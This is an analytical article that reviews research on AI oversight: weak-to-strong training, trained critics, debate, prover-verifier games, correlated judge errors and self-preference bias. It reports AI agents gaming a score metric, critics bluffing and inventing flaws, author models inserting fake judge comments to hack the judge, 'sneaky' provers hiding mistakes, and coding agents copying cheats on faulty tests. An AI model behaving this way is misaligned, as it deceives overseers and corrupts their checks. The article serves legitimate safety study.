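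The experiments may also make the problem look easier than it will be. GPT-4 had probably learned little about the mistakes a GPT-2-level model makes, but future models will have learned a great deal about how people think, so human errors could be easy for them to imitate. GPT-4 was also trained on text by people who could do these tasks well, whereas a model that surpasses everyone may have no written examples of good performance to learn from.

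### What disagreement with the supervisor can reveal

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved how much a student gains under certain assumptions. For tasks where the answer is a number and the error is the average squared difference,

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between student and supervisor.

If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the student's predictions still differ from the supervisor's by 0.05 after training, the student's error is at most 0.15. This difference measures how much of the supervisor's error the student did not learn.

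The proof is a version of Pythagoras' theorem. Each way of answering the questions is represented as a point in space, with squared distance as the measure of error. The student can reach only some region of this space, and training moves it to the point in that region closest to the supervisor. If the region contains the truth and is convex, meaning it includes the straight line between any two of its points, then the angle at the student's point between the supervisor and the truth is at least 90 degrees. The supervisor is therefore further from the truth than the student is.

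Measuring disagreement doesn't require correct answers, so the result seems to offer a way to estimate the student's improvement on work that people cannot grade. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to tasks that sort items into categories. The original result still holds under small departures from its assumptions, but with a weaker guarantee.

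But the student has to fit its labels as closely as it can and fail only where they conflict with what it knows. A student could disagree for other reasons. If a critic learned to ignore every label about login flaws, it would disagree with its supervisor more and its critiques would get worse. We could not tell this critic from one that had learned not to repeat its supervisor's mistakes by looking only at how often each disagreed.

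In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained strong "student" models to prefer harmless replies, using a weaker model's labels, while a second reward favoured a conflicting goal, such as helpfulness. Among the cases a student got wrong only because of the second reward, its "deception score" was the share in which the strong model knew the answer and the weaker supervisor didn't. In the main experiments on predicting preferences, scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5. They rose as the capability gap between the two models widened.

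This measure records where errors occur, not why, so "deception" is a strong word for it. A simpler explanation is that a supervisor's labels give little guidance on cases it doesn't understand, so a competing reward can determine the student's behaviour there even if the student doesn't know what its supervisor knows. Training only on the supervisor's confident and correct labels did not lower the scores, which fits this explanation, because the student then had no labels for the difficult cases. Yang and colleagues favour the explanation that stronger models are more prone to deceive, because the scores grew faster than the number of cases that only the strong model understood. The models tested were mostly small and older, and the evidence isn't enough to choose between the two explanations.

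Either way, a critic trained like this could report every kind of flaw its trainers recognise and miss the rest, so spot checks by the same trainers would overstate its reliability. Adding a model of intermediate strength, which learned from the weak supervisor and then taught the student, lowered the scores but did not remove the problem.

### Claude agents as researchers

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) reported that AI agents had made rapid progress on weak-to-strong training. Two of the company's researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a chat task, with a small Qwen model supervising a larger one. Their best method recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, sharing their findings on a forum, and reached 0.97. The agents worked about 800 hours in total and cost roughly $18,000.

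Some of their methods resemble what the theory recommends. One, which recovered 0.75, kept half of the training examples. It favoured examples whose labels matched those of other examples the strong model represented as similar. This would tend to remove isolated mistakes like the "incredible waste of time" one.

The 0.97 overstates how well the methods work, though, because the agents could submit as many attempts as they liked and see the score each time, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. Results on tasks they had not worked on are more informative. Their best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, where it scored about double the human baseline. Their second-best recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made coding results worse.

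The success also did not carry over to a production model. Anthropic tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its own training systems and found no statistically significant improvement. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical report by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports a gain of half a point. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as one that had recovered 0.78 in the original test, not 0.97. The researchers suspect that they asked the larger model for its preferences in too simple a way, so the trial is weak evidence about whether a better attempt would work.

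The study also unintentionally tested people's ability to oversee a stronger model, because the agents repeatedly tried to raise their score without solving the problem. In mathematics, one agent found that the most common answer to a question was usually correct and told the student to choose it, ignoring the supervisor. In coding, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Some found correct answers by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score went up.

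The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, but they could detect them and disqualify the results because they understood the agents' methods. They report that understanding and checking the solutions took far less time than inventing them would have. That supports Christiano's view that evaluation is easier than production. However, this evidence comes from a problem chosen for its single, objective score. Calculating the performance gap recovered requires correct answers, which nobody would have for the work that most needs a stronger critic. Anthropic expects evaluation to become the bottleneck in this kind of research.

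### How oversight fails as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how quickly a weak overseer loses its grip. They treat oversight as a contest and borrow the Elo rating system from chess. If the overseer has a rating of G in a particular game and the model trying to defeat it has a rating of H, the overseer wins with probability

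1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400)).

Equal ratings give a 50% chance of winning, and a deficit of 400 points gives about 9%. The researchers then relate skill at each game to general ability, measured by scores from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between chatbot answers. In their model, skill stays flat until a system is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off when extra ability stops helping. Whether oversight becomes more or less likely to succeed as general ability rises therefore depends on which side gains more skill from each extra point.

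An overseer can check a much stronger model in steps. It checks a slightly stronger model first, and if that succeeds, the newly trusted model can check the next one. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point Elo advantage over a model of equal general ability, and skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability. An overseer checking a model 1,200 points more capable in one step would be 800 points behind and have about a 1% chance of success. With six steps of 200 points each, every overseer is 200 points ahead and succeeds 76% of the time, but the chance that all six succeed is only 19%. With more than six steps, the overall chance falls again.

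Engels and colleagues fitted such lines to results from four games between language models. They then estimated the overseer's chance against a model 400 points stronger in general ability, using the best number of steps:

- 51.7% in a debate, with the overseer as judge
- 13.5% in the party game Mafia, where players must identify a hidden enemy
- 10.0% at detecting a hidden backdoor in a program
- 9.4% in a simulated attempt by an AI to escape its developer

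The chances of successful oversight fall further as the gap between the overseer and the model widens. Debate has by far the highest success rate, at 51.7%, but a judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time, so this is almost no oversight. It is encouraging, though, that more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained no overall advantage.

The backdoor game is the closest to the programmer's problem. The attacker had to add hidden behaviour to a program so that it still passed its original tests but gave a wrong output on an input the attacker chose. More capable attackers won more often, but only because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of weaker models. In the games played, even the strongest attackers did not clearly win more than half the time against the weakest overseers, so the 10.0% seems to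 come from extending the fitted lines beyond the observed results.

All four estimates depend on assumptions that could fail in either direction. The researchers told models to play the adversary but did not train them for it, and a trained attacker might do better. The backdoors were often obvious to human readers, but real ones might not be. Chatbot Arena votes reflect style as well as ability. A wide gap in ability also doesn't always do so much harm. In the simulations by Wachowiak and colleagues, weak wardens were almost as protective as strong ones, and telling the protected model to be sceptical worked almost as well as some wardens.

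A chain of overseers looks most reliable if we assume that each model succeeds or fails independently, but they may share weaknesses. If the first trusted model cannot recognise some kind of login flaw, it may approve a second model with the same weakness, which may approve a third. The chain could pass every check its models know how to make and still miss the flaw on line 900, leaving the programmer to find it.

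## What does training do to a critic?

A company whose critic missed the flaw on line 900 could try to train a better one. It would show the critic thousands of code changes and reward it for doing well, but it would first have to decide what "well" means. It could reward the critic for persuading the judge, for reporting flaws that a test later confirms, or for giving verdicts that match known answers, and each of these rewards encourages different errors.

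### Paying for confirmed flaws

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, trained a critic to name one likely flaw in a piece of work, such as a false statement in a short biography or an input on which a program would fail. An external checker then tested only that claim. If the checker confirmed the flaw, the critic received a reward of 1 and the author model received 0; otherwise the rewards were reversed. One failure is enough to reject the work, because fully correct work must pass every possible check.

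This raised the share of correct facts in the author model's eight-sentence biographies from 65.3% to 88.9%, using 77,000 checks. A method that checked every fact needed 439,000 checks and reached 86.7%.

This critic made many false objections, but they do little harm under this scheme because the checker rejects them. Late in training, about 60% of the facts it picked as suspicious were true. It also had to pick a fact every time, so it could never report that a biography was sound. Without the checker, a programmer who received its objections would mostly be investigating flaws that didn't exist.

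Missed flaws are the bigger risk, because the critic gets no reward for a flaw the checker cannot confirm. Suppose the fault on line 900 appears only when two servers' clocks differ, and the company tests its code on one server. The critic would get no more reward for reporting that fault than for inventing one. The reward is also the same for a trivial flaw as for a disastrous one, so training encourages the critic to report whichever is easier to prove.

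The checker has to be reliable, too. When Wu and colleagues replaced its results with random ones, the share of facts that a smaller author model got right fell slightly over training, from 61.9% to 60.7%.

In another version of the experiments, only the author model was trained. In programming, the share of the untrained critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, because the author model learned to avoid what the critic looked for. When the critic trained alongside the author model, the share stayed above 39%. In the biographies, the author model facing an untrained critic got a slightly higher share of its facts right, partly by including about 22 facts per biography instead of 26.

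### Paying for known answers

If a company has problems with known answers, it can reward the critic for helping the author model reach them. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with school mathematics problems. The author model answered a problem, the critic commented, and the author model answered again. When the critic's reward depended on whether the second answer was correct, the critic became too cautious. Its comments led the author model to abandon fewer right answers, but also to correct too few wrong ones. The researchers then tried a reward of 1 when a wrong answer became right and 0.2 when a right answer stayed right. This made the critic too aggressive, and the author model abandoned more right answers.

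A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that an author model told to revise corrects a wrong answer half the time and keeps a right one 70% of the time. If p is the chance that the first answer is right, approving it earns the critic 0.2 × p on average, and demanding a revision earns

0.5 × (1 − p) + 0.2 × 0.7 × p.

The critic gets a higher expected reward by demanding a revision whenever p is below 89%. But a revision makes the final answer more likely to be right only when p is below 62.5%.

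Xi and colleagues found that each of these rewards made the critic better at judging either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at judging the other kind. They got better results by training the critic in two stages. The first rewarded it only for correct verdicts, and the second also rewarded it for the revised answer.

A revision can succeed even when the critique identified no error. If a critic writes only "check your algebra again," the author model may reread its work and find the mistake itself. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) therefore keeps a critique for training only if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a separate check for relevance and usefulness.

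Paying only for verdicts leaves a different gap. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to mark mathematical proofs as 1 (rigorous), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). Its reward was

1 − |its mark − the expert's mark|.

A critic can earn the full reward by giving a bad proof a 0 and inventing the reasons. Under this scheme, a critic that rejected the login change because of line 340 would earn as much as one that found the real fault on line 212.

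### Paying for the judge's verdict

Much of the work that most needs a critic has no answer key or decisive test, so the company has to rely on a judge's opinion. Suppose the code is sound and the judge believes one false objection in ten. If the critic gets 1 point whenever the judge rejects the code, it averages 0.1 by inventing a flaw and gets 0 by admitting it found none. Training will therefore favour inventing flaws, even though the judge dismisses most of them.

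*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first gains in judges' accuracy from training debaters, on questions about stories and with the sides assigned in advance. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, let the author model choose its own answer. At Google DeepMind, they trained one model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both author and critic on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training and could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. It read each solution and critique and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If r is the share of votes for the author model,

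author's reward = r

critic's reward = 1 − r.

Six votes out of eight would give the author model 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

Without a critic, the author model learned to exploit the judge. Its accuracy rose at first and then fell, while its reward kept rising. It began inserting comments written as if by the judge or an opponent, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. Meanwhile, the judge's evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

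When the critic took part, the judge's verdicts stayed about as accurate as they had been at the start for much longer, and the author model's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. The researchers measured the judge by the correlation between its verdicts and the truth. The author model's accuracy on new problems peaked at these levels:

| Source of the author model's reward | Peak accuracy |
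|---|---|
| Judge, with no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's opinion and training on the truth. The gain of two percentage points is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider the steadiness more important. A company without an answer key cannot see when accuracy has peaked, so it needs a method that does no harm if training continues too long.

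Some of the delay in judge hacking could be due to slower learning. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable with two players, and only half of the training examples taught the author model to solve problems. The figures also come from only three runs without a critic, four with one, and a single run on correct answers.

### The word limit

All the debate runs limited critiques to 50 to 150 words. In earlier trials without a limit, critiques grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Accuracy then collapsed, according to a shorter account by Brown-Cohen and Kenton with the same title. If the critic wins whatever the author model writes, right and wrong solutions receive the same reward, so training no longer favours correct mathematics. Kenton and colleagues think training with debate leads to judge hacking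 by default, unless something restricts the players.

The limit also restricts honest critics. A critic can point out in 50 words that a solution divides by zero, but it might need 500 to explain why a plausible step fails in one unusual case. The limit therefore favours flaws that are quick to explain. A login fault that depends on three distant functions would be harder to report within the limit, although the programmer is least likely to find that kind of fault alone.

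### What the critic learned

Even with the limit, the critic did not become a candid reviewer. It pointed out steps that the author model had skipped, but it also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. In most runs it was instructed to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. In another run it was instructed to argue against every solution, and it ended up behaving the same way. Rewarding a critic for winning may therefore override an instruction to be honest, which is a reason to be cautious about trusting its motives.

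The critic behaved worse when the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic then relied mostly on bluffs, making up quotations or falsely claiming that the author model had misread the problem. Letting the author model reply kept the judge more accurate, and the author model was nearly as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and no reply. Rebuttals had made no measurable difference to single verdicts in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, so they may matter more in training, where a critic has time to learn which bluffs work.

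Kenton and colleagues also told the author model to give wrong answers. It did so at first, though in one case it wrote that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. Training then taught it to ignore the instruction, because correct solutions won more votes. The researchers also told a critic to mislead the weakened judge. Despite training, the critic kept inventing arithmetic errors, and the judge kept accepting them. The author model still became about as accurate as it did with an ordinary critic.

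In another experiment, the researchers trained only the critic, using the correct answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for that, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The researchers don't know whether it improved slowly because the judge's verdicts were too erratic to learn from or because the judge changed them too rarely.

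These faults matter less for the researchers' purpose than for the programmer's. Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that they discard the critic and keep only the author model's first answer when people use the system. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. They would still say the method was working if the critic lied, as long as the author model's answers were correct. Their result is therefore evidence that an adversarial critic can help train a better author model. The result gives the programmer little reason to believe what such a critic reports, and even less to rely on its silence, which the critic has learned to avoid.

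They add that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try to win. Two models that were already misaligned could collude against the judge, so the method has to start with models that would not.

### Why similar experiments ended differently

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained an author model and a critic on easier mathematics problems. The author model became more accurate there too, but judge hacking got worse. The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge rejected a growing number of correct ones. In a version where the critic spoke twice, it would first agree that the solution seemed correct, then call it wrong in its last turn, when the author model could no longer reply.

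An author model can still learn from such a judge. If the judge hypothetically accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, a correct solution still receives four times as much reward on average. The same judge would be much less useful to the programmer, because it would reject four out of five correct code changes.

Several design differences could explain why the critics turned out differently. The model that Wells and colleagues used could already solve most of the problems, so the critic had few real flaws to find and could increase its reward mainly by bluffing. Its statements could run to 768 tokens, several times the limit that Kenton and colleagues set. One of the two judges was also a small model, although the same behaviour still appeared, more slowly, with a judge as capable as the debaters. Speaking last probably isn't the whole explanation, because the critic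 also spoke last in the main Google DeepMind experiment. Nobody has yet changed these features one at a time.

Gould and colleagues (2026) question whether the critic needs training at all. They imitated training by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting those that did best with the judge. Including a critique generally led to more accurate solutions, but the most damaging critique helped little more than an ordinary one.

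This seems to conflict with the experiment by Wu and colleagues, in which the untrained critic's tests found fewer and fewer errors. Kenton and colleagues likewise found that debate with a critic that didn't learn was no better than having no critic. The most likely explanation is that selection only picks among things the author model already writes. The model can't learn the critic's habits and avoid them, so a critic that never changes looks good enough. Gould and colleagues also used only 28 questions in their main experiments, too few to detect a small benefit.

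### Training the author model to be checkable

A company can also make the critic's job easier by training the author model to write work that is easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this at OpenAI with grade-school math problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They first trained a model only to get the right answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as this training continued.

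The researchers then turned the task into a game with a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier:

1. The verifier learns from known answers to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
2. The prover learns two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns the most for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns the most for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
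3. A new verifier trains on solutions that include the latest deceptive ones, and the game repeats.

Over successive rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People also judged the helpful solutions more accurately and quickly, although training had used only a small model in place of people. By the end, people could check the solutions as easily as those from before training, and more of the solutions were correct. They were still less accurate than those of the model trained only for right answers, and the researchers call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

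People also became worse at spotting the errors in the sneaky solutions. That result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. If it holds, the same game that makes honest work clearer also produces a model good at hiding mistakes. Such a model could help make practice material for critics.

The verifier's size mattered. The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power in training. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. At equal size, the verifier did not become harder to fool, possibly because the prover could predict its mistakes too easily. Better settings might have made these two sizes work, so the limits are not firm.

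The verifier in this game could learn from being fooled, while the judge in the Google DeepMind experiment stayed the same and needed a word limit to protect it. But the verifier learned from known answers, which Kenton and colleagues deliberately did not use.

### Who checks the critic?

Shao and colleagues had noticed that their proof checker could earn full marks with invented faults, so they trained a second checker to read its reports. Experts first graded a set of reports on whether the faults were real and justified the mark. The second checker learned to predict these grades, and its grade then became part of the first checker's reward:

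reward = accuracy of the mark × quality of the report.

The report also had to be in the right format. The two parts of the reward are multiplied, so a correct mark with worthless reasons earns nothing. The average quality of reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the marks stayed as accurate as before. But the second checker also produced these quality scores, so some of the improvement could come from the first checker learning to write reports that the second scores highly.

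Checking a reported fault is easier than finding one, so a chain of checkers can end with a person who has relatively little to do. Suppose a critic reports 1,000 faults and 150 of them are invented. A second checker removes 90% of the invented ones and wrongly dismisses 5% of the real ones. That leaves about 808 real faults and 15 invented ones, so fewer than 2% of the surviving reports are false, and a third checker would have few invented faults left to remove. But the second checker has also dismissed about 42 real faults, and the programmer will assume the critic never reported them.

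In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues labelled proofs without human help. The first checker examined each new proof several times, and the second checker voted on whether the reported faults were real. A proof with no confirmed faults received full marks as a training example. The researchers report that these labels agreed well with experts' judgements. Experts gave the finished system 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition where the best human score was 90.

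In this procedure, a proof gets full marks only if repeated checks find no flaw in it. For the hardest problems, the system keeps revising until a proof passes 64 checks. If each check has an independent 5% chance of catching a certain flaw, the flaw will get past all 64 only about 4% of the time. But if the model cannot recognise that kind of flaw at all, the flaw will get past any number of checks.

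Another checker also gives the models below it something new to exploit. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong training against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something prevents this. The chain of checkers therefore needs to end in evidence that a model's arguments can't change, such as the result of a test or a proof checker, or in people who regularly grade fresh samples. A second checker that only reviews the critic's reports also has nothing to examine for line 900, because the critic reported nothing about it.

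## Can a model check its own work, or that of a similar model?

A company that wants another check on line 900 could run the critic again, use a different critic, or ask a person. How much the new reviewer adds depends on how many of the first critic's missed flaws it catches. Suppose a person misses 30% of flaws and a critic misses 10%. If their misses are independent, only 3% of flaws get past both. If the person also misses everything the critic misses, 10% get past both, the same as with the critic alone.

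Most pairs of reviewers probably fall somewhere in between. If a and b are their miss rates and r is the correlation between their misses,

share of flaws both miss = a × b + r × √(a × (1 − a) × b × (1 − b)).

The correlation between two reviewers' errors, r, is 0 if the reviewers are independent and 1 if they always miss the same flaws. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured similar correlations between the errors of AI forecasters and found 0.68 for copies of one model and 0.40 for different models. If critics behaved similarly and each missed 10% of flaws, two copies of one model would together miss 7.1%, and two different models would miss 4.6%. Two independent critics would miss 1%.

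The person who misses 30% would therefore be a better second reviewer than a copy of the critic only if r is below about 0.3. It could easily be higher, because people often struggle with the same things models do. The results for unaided groups and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the study by Shi and colleagues imply an r of about 0.39. A programmer who skims the code because the critic reported nothing would push r up further.

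### Models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same developer agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even from different developers. Some of the agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, since good models would then agree on a correct answer that was marked wrong.

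An AI judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is checking will mark the wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same developer.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that this favouritism extends beyond a single developer. They had nine AI judges mark written answers without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, approved 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

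They also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. If this continues, upgrading both the author model and the critic would lower their miss rates but raise the correlation between their misses. The researchers don't know why the mistakes are becoming more similar. They also couldn't test the effect of similarity directly, because nobody has a good way to make a model less similar to others without harming its abilities.

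### Panels of AI judges

A larger panel helps less than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. If k judges have an average error correlation of r, the panel carries about as much information as

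k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent judges. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would have produced fewer than one such case. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

Disagreeing with most people isn't always a mistake when a sentence is ambiguous. But Kohli got a similar figure, 2.0, on a test with fixed answers, where the task was to pick the better of two responses. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a panel of ten open models was worth about 3.5 independent judges.

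The panel's majority vote beat its best member by 0.2 percentage points on one of Kohli's four sets of items and lost by 2.5 to 6.5 points on the others. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested all ten possible three-judge juries drawn from its five best small models. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. These judges could see the reference answer, so the result is weak evidence about how well juries find flaws unaided. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also reports that no jury clearly beat the best single judge in any of seven comparisons. But a company without an answer key wouldn't know which judge was best, so a panel may still be safer than picking one at random.

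Voting is also a poor way to combine critics. If three critics vote on the login change and two miss the fault on line 900, they outvote the one that found it. If the critics submit failing tests instead, one test is enough to prove the fault, however many critics miss it. Running the tests also exposes false objections.

Letting the judges discuss their verdicts didn't help either. Laddha and colleagues had three judges criticise each other's verdicts and revise their own, and in every set-up this was less accurate than the strongest judge working alone. The researchers suspect that a judge with the right verdict can be swayed by a wrong one stated confidently. A company using several critics should therefore collect each critic's report before that critic sees the others' reports.

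### From failed self-correction to built-in checking

In early work on self-checking, Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that models often failed to correct their own reasoning without useful outside information, according to *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026). A model might fail because it lacks the knowledge to correct an error, or because it has that knowledge but doesn't use it.

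*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by putting the same error in either the user's message or the model's own unfinished reply. A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% in its own reply has a "blind spot" of 65%, because its recovery rate is 65% lower. The average blind spot across 14 models was 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the error removed most of it, so these models often knew enough to correct the mistake.

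The blind spot was small or absent in reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Tsui attributes the difference to training data. Typical training examples for ordinary chatbots contained almost no phrases such as "wait" or "hold on", while those in two large sets of reasoning data contained 30 and 170. When Tsui trained a small chatbot model on 5,306 reasoning examples, its blind spot shrank by 76%, even though most of the test problems were mathematical and few of the training examples were. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes methods that train self-correction directly, using reinforcement learning to improve a model's revisions over several turns.

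The 64.5% comes from errors that Tsui inserted, many of them obvious. When models saw their own natural errors presented as someone else's, they caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models as both solvers and checkers. They measured how much a checker improves the results if the solver keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer:

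gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a solver is right 80% of the time and a checker accepts 95% of the solver's right answers. If the checker also accepts 60% of the wrong answers, 86% of the accepted answers are right, 6 points above the solver's 80%. If it accepts only 30% of the wrong answers, 93% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 13 points.

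Models gained most when a model from another family checked their answers, and least when they checked their own. The more a checker's solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong answers it accepted. Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking themselves again, probably because they had already checked their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% from two older families. Self-checking therefore now works mainly while a model is producing its answer. If the same model later reports no errors, it has probably overlooked any it missed the first time.

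Checkers were more useful for Sudoku, logic and mathematics than for factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

### Going easy on its own work

A critic could also recognise a flaw and still judge it too leniently. The first warning sign was that models preferred their own writing. According to *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 could recognise its own text, and linked this ability to its preference for that text. But a model should prefer its own answers when they are better, and *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early measurements did not separate bias from real differences in quality.

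Newer studies avoid this problem by comparing different judges' verdicts on the same work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every AI judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it, even though authorship was hidden.

Khullar and colleagues also kept the judge the same and changed only where it saw the work. A model wrote a code patch, then rated it in either the same conversation or a new one. In the new conversation, it had a 99% chance of rating a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen failing one. That chance fell to 92% when it rated the patch in its next turn and 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. Ratings rose most for bad patches. In another test, models were five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions planted in the project.

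Longer reasoning didn't reliably help. Telling the model in a new conversation that it had written the patch made little difference, so the bias seems to come from the conversation itself. The tests were short and simple, so the effect may differ in long projects.

Khullar and colleagues think deliberate scheming is very unlikely here, though the effect can look like collusion, in which copies of a model cover for each other. A lenient verdict is therefore weak evidence of collusion, and a critic shown to have no plan to collude may still be too lenient. A company could also miss the bias in testing, because it was much weaker when models rated patches written by others. A critic could do well on those patches and still approve too much of its own work.

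### Conduct it has seen accepted

A critic may also take its standards from what others have accepted, as one analysis agent seemed to do in the Hugging Face investigation.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested how accepted cheating spreads among coding agents. Each problem came with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Agents could submit correct code anyway or report the test, but the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. When working alone, 7% of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. In teams, a shared record showed each teammate's code and labelled it "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

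An accepted cheat made every OpenAI model tested cheat more, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Cheating also spread without acceptance labels. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

These agents were writing code. When Vaid used GPT-5.6 Luna as a reviewer instead, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so a model that readily copies a cheat can still reject one. However, the experiments varied what the code-writing agents had seen, but not what the reviewer had seen. The cheats were also fairly blatant, such as code that returned the expected answer for one particular input. It is unclear whether a critic would become lenient after reading many accepted cheats, or would miss subtler ones.

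The answer may depend on why the agents copied. If they treated acceptance as permission, a critic might do the same. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, which supports this explanation. But agents could also learn from the record how to pass a test that no correct program could pass, which would explain why most still copied after the reversal. A critic has no test to pass, so this second reason should affect it less.

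In the study, the reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the record (34%) cheated too. When a teammate warned agents about a cheat, 20% copied it if it had no label, but 82% copied it if it was already marked as accepted. A critic should therefore report before anyone accepts the work. Keeping rejected code away from other agents might also help, though Vaid has not tested this.

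### Which remedies help?

Giving the critic a fresh context, meaning a new conversation with only the work and the task, is easy and is the best-supported way to reduce leniency. It largely removed the bias that Khullar and colleagues found. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% among agents that had started with an empty record. But a fresh context cannot supply missing knowledge, and the models Tsui tested still missed most of their own natural errors when these were presented as someone else's.

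Hiding the author's name does very little to stop a model from favouring its own answers when it acts as a judge. In the medical study, this preference was about 8% smaller when the names were visible. A judge may recognise its own work without a label, and *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found a stronger preference when judges recognised their own work.

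A critic from another developer usually helps, but not by a predictable amount. Lu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that it helps, because they measured how often checkers accepted a solver's mistakes. But in each of the three pairs of Kohli's judges with the most similar errors, the two judges came from different developers. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. A company should therefore check which errors its author model and critic both miss instead of relying on brand names.

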